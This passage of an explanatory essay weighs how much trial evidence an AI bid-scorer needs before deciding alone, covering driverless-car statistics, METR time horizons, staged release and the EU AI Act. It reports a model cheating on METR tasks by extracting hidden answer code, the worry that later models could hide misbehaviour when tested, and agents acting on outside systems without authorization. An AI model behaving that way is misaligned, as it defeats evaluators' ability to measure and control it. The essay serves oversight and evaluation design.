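In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars for the American research institute RAND. People in the United States were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need

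3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, they would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are so much more common that a few million miles without one would be enough to match the human rate. The safer a system is, the harder it is to prove how safe it is, because there are fewer failures to count.

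Waymo's cars have now driven almost 275 million miles, but with more than one version of the software. The software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the calculation assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. If the ministry awards 500 contracts a year, it needs six years to collect 3,000 trials. It would never collect 3,000 trials of one version if the supplier updated its model every few months.

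Failures also tend to come in clusters, which can make it harder to tell whether a system is improving. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed reports from California, where companies recorded each time a test car left self-driving mode. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2 per cent a month. But the monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce, and after allowing for this, the researchers could no longer distinguish the fall from no change. Cruise's rate fell by about 7 per cent a month, which they could still distinguish from no change after the same correction.

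Random trials also reveal little about deliberate attacks. Suppose one possible bid in a million fools the scorer. In 3,000 random trials, the ministry would almost certainly see no failures, since its chance of coming across such a bid is about 0.3 per cent. But a bidder who has found one by experiment will submit it, just as the players who knew the ring trick used it against a superhuman Go program. The failure rate on random bids doesn't limit his chance of success. Rabanser and colleagues study only natural variation and accidental faults, so their measures don't cover attacks either. The ministry would need a separate test in which skilled people try to fool the scorer, and even that would show only what those people could do.

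### Fewer errors at a higher price

The ministry also needs to know what the errors cost. Suppose a machine errs in 1 per cent of cases at an average cost of 100, and an official errs in 3 per cent at an average cost of 20. Over 1,000 cases:

| | Errors | Cost of each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Official | 30 | 20 | 600 |

The machine is right more often than the official but loses two-thirds more. This could happen if the official mostly errs by choosing the second-best builder, while the machine sometimes picks a firm that can't build a road at all. At these costs, the machine would have to err in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases to be the better choice.

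The average cost may be hard to find out. The machine's ten errors could cost 100 each, or nine could cost nothing and one could cost 1,000. In the second case, a trial of 300 bids has a 74 per cent chance of missing the expensive error. The ministry would then typically see about three harmless errors and conclude that the machine was much cheaper than its officials.

Pan and colleagues report that AI agents commonly fail in this second way, with many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent. In their airline tests, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

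### Measuring agents that cheat

METR measures how long a task AI agents can handle. It pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks, records how long they take, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50 per cent time horizon* as the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success four times in five.

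Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. Suppose also that its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Success at 80 per cent means odds of four to one, so the 80 per cent horizon is two hours. At 99 per cent the odds are 99 to one, and the horizon is just under five minutes. The gap differs between agents because METR fits a separate curve to each. A headline horizon of eight hours would therefore be a poor basis for letting an agent award contracts.

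METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. By the rule of 3/n, an agent would need about 300 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 per cent, even at a single task length. The current set has only 228 tasks of all lengths, and 31 of them take a person at least eight hours, according to METR (2026).

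Even the 50 per cent figures are rough. METR (2026) reports that a correction to the statistical model cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that many people overstate its precision. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and answers that a program can mark.

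OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a different problem. In its evaluation of that model, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
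|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes gives it credit for a skill the tasks weren't meant to measure.

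A buyer who wants to delegate decisions has good reason to follow METR's usual rule and count cheating as failure, however clever it is. If the ministry asks for a fair award and the agent edits the score sheet, the agent has failed. But the rule works only when somebody detects the cheating. METR found it fairly reassuring that this model misbehaved so openly, since that suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability when the system may know it is being tested.

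METR also did this work under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published account. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Pan and colleagues cite security evaluations in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond cheating on their tests and acted on outside systems without authorization.

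### Conditions for deciding alone

How low a system's failure rate must be before it decides alone depends on how often people get the same decision wrong and how much harm an error does. If the ministry's officials choose badly in one case out of 20 and the machine's errors are no more harmful, a failure rate below 5 per cent would be an improvement, and 60 trials without a failure would support that claim. Requiring 3,000 such trials would leave the worse decision-maker in charge for years. For a decision that could kill somebody, even 3,000 would be far too few. The ministry can't always collect enough evidence beforehand, so it also has to limit the harm the system can do until it has enough.

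One way is to let the system pass a case to an official instead of deciding it. Suppose a wrong award costs 100 and an official's review costs 2. If the official would get the case right, the system should decide alone only when its chance of being wrong is below 2 per cent. Pan and colleagues count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. The threshold is useful only if the system's confidence separates good decisions from bad ones, and the airline tests give little reason to assume that without checking. The ministry should also count how many cases the scorer passes to officials.

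The ministry can also make decisions easier to undo. Pan and colleagues add *recoverability* to the four dimensions, meaning how well people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. Suppose the ministry makes 20 awards a day and a faulty update makes every one wrong. There will be 40 bad awards if somebody notices after two days, and 600 if nobody notices for 30. If the ministry waits ten days before signing each contract, it can cancel all 40 without breaking a contract, but only the last 200 of the 600. For actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting the archive, the ministry should keep asking for a person's approval until the controls have proved reliable in use.

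The scorer should also have no more power than its task requires. It needs to read bids, but not to edit old records, send payments or change its own criteria. Written instructions are not enough, since the scorer may misread them or follow somebody else's. Pan and colleagues recommend a separate program that checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect and that the agent can't switch off. The ministry could also limit the scorer to small road contracts and leave solar parks to the committee until it has enough examples of them.

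Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't prove a car safe before its release, so they wanted regulations that could change as the evidence grew. The ministry could likewise release the scorer in stages. For the first year it would run silently beside the committee, with no effect on awards. It would then decide the smallest contracts, and later larger ones, as long as it stayed below an agreed failure rate at each stage. After any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, even one that fixes a fault, the ministry would have to test the affected parts again, because the earlier results came from a different system.

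A losing firm also needs a way to appeal. It may know something that isn't in the file, for example that the archive attributes a late delivery to the wrong company. The appeal has to go to a person who can look beyond the scorer's inputs and reverse the award, because a consistent scorer will repeat its mistake if it is run again on the same inputs.

Appeals reveal only some errors, because a firm that wins unfairly won't complain and a firm that loses may not know why. So the ministry can't treat the number of successful appeals as its error rate. It should also have officials examine a random sample of awards that nobody challenged.

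### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this into legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires such a system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article suggests back-up and fail-safe plans for this. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become future inputs.

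The article also requires the system to resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components such as a pretrained model, and adversarial inputs.

These duties have not started yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

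Article 15 sets no maximum error rate and no number of trials. That is understandable in a law that covers both exam marking and border control, but it leaves providers to argue about what is "appropriate". The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention awarding public contracts, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the bid scorer. The ministry could still write them into its contract with the supplier, along with a maximum error rate and the number of trials needed to show that the system meets it.
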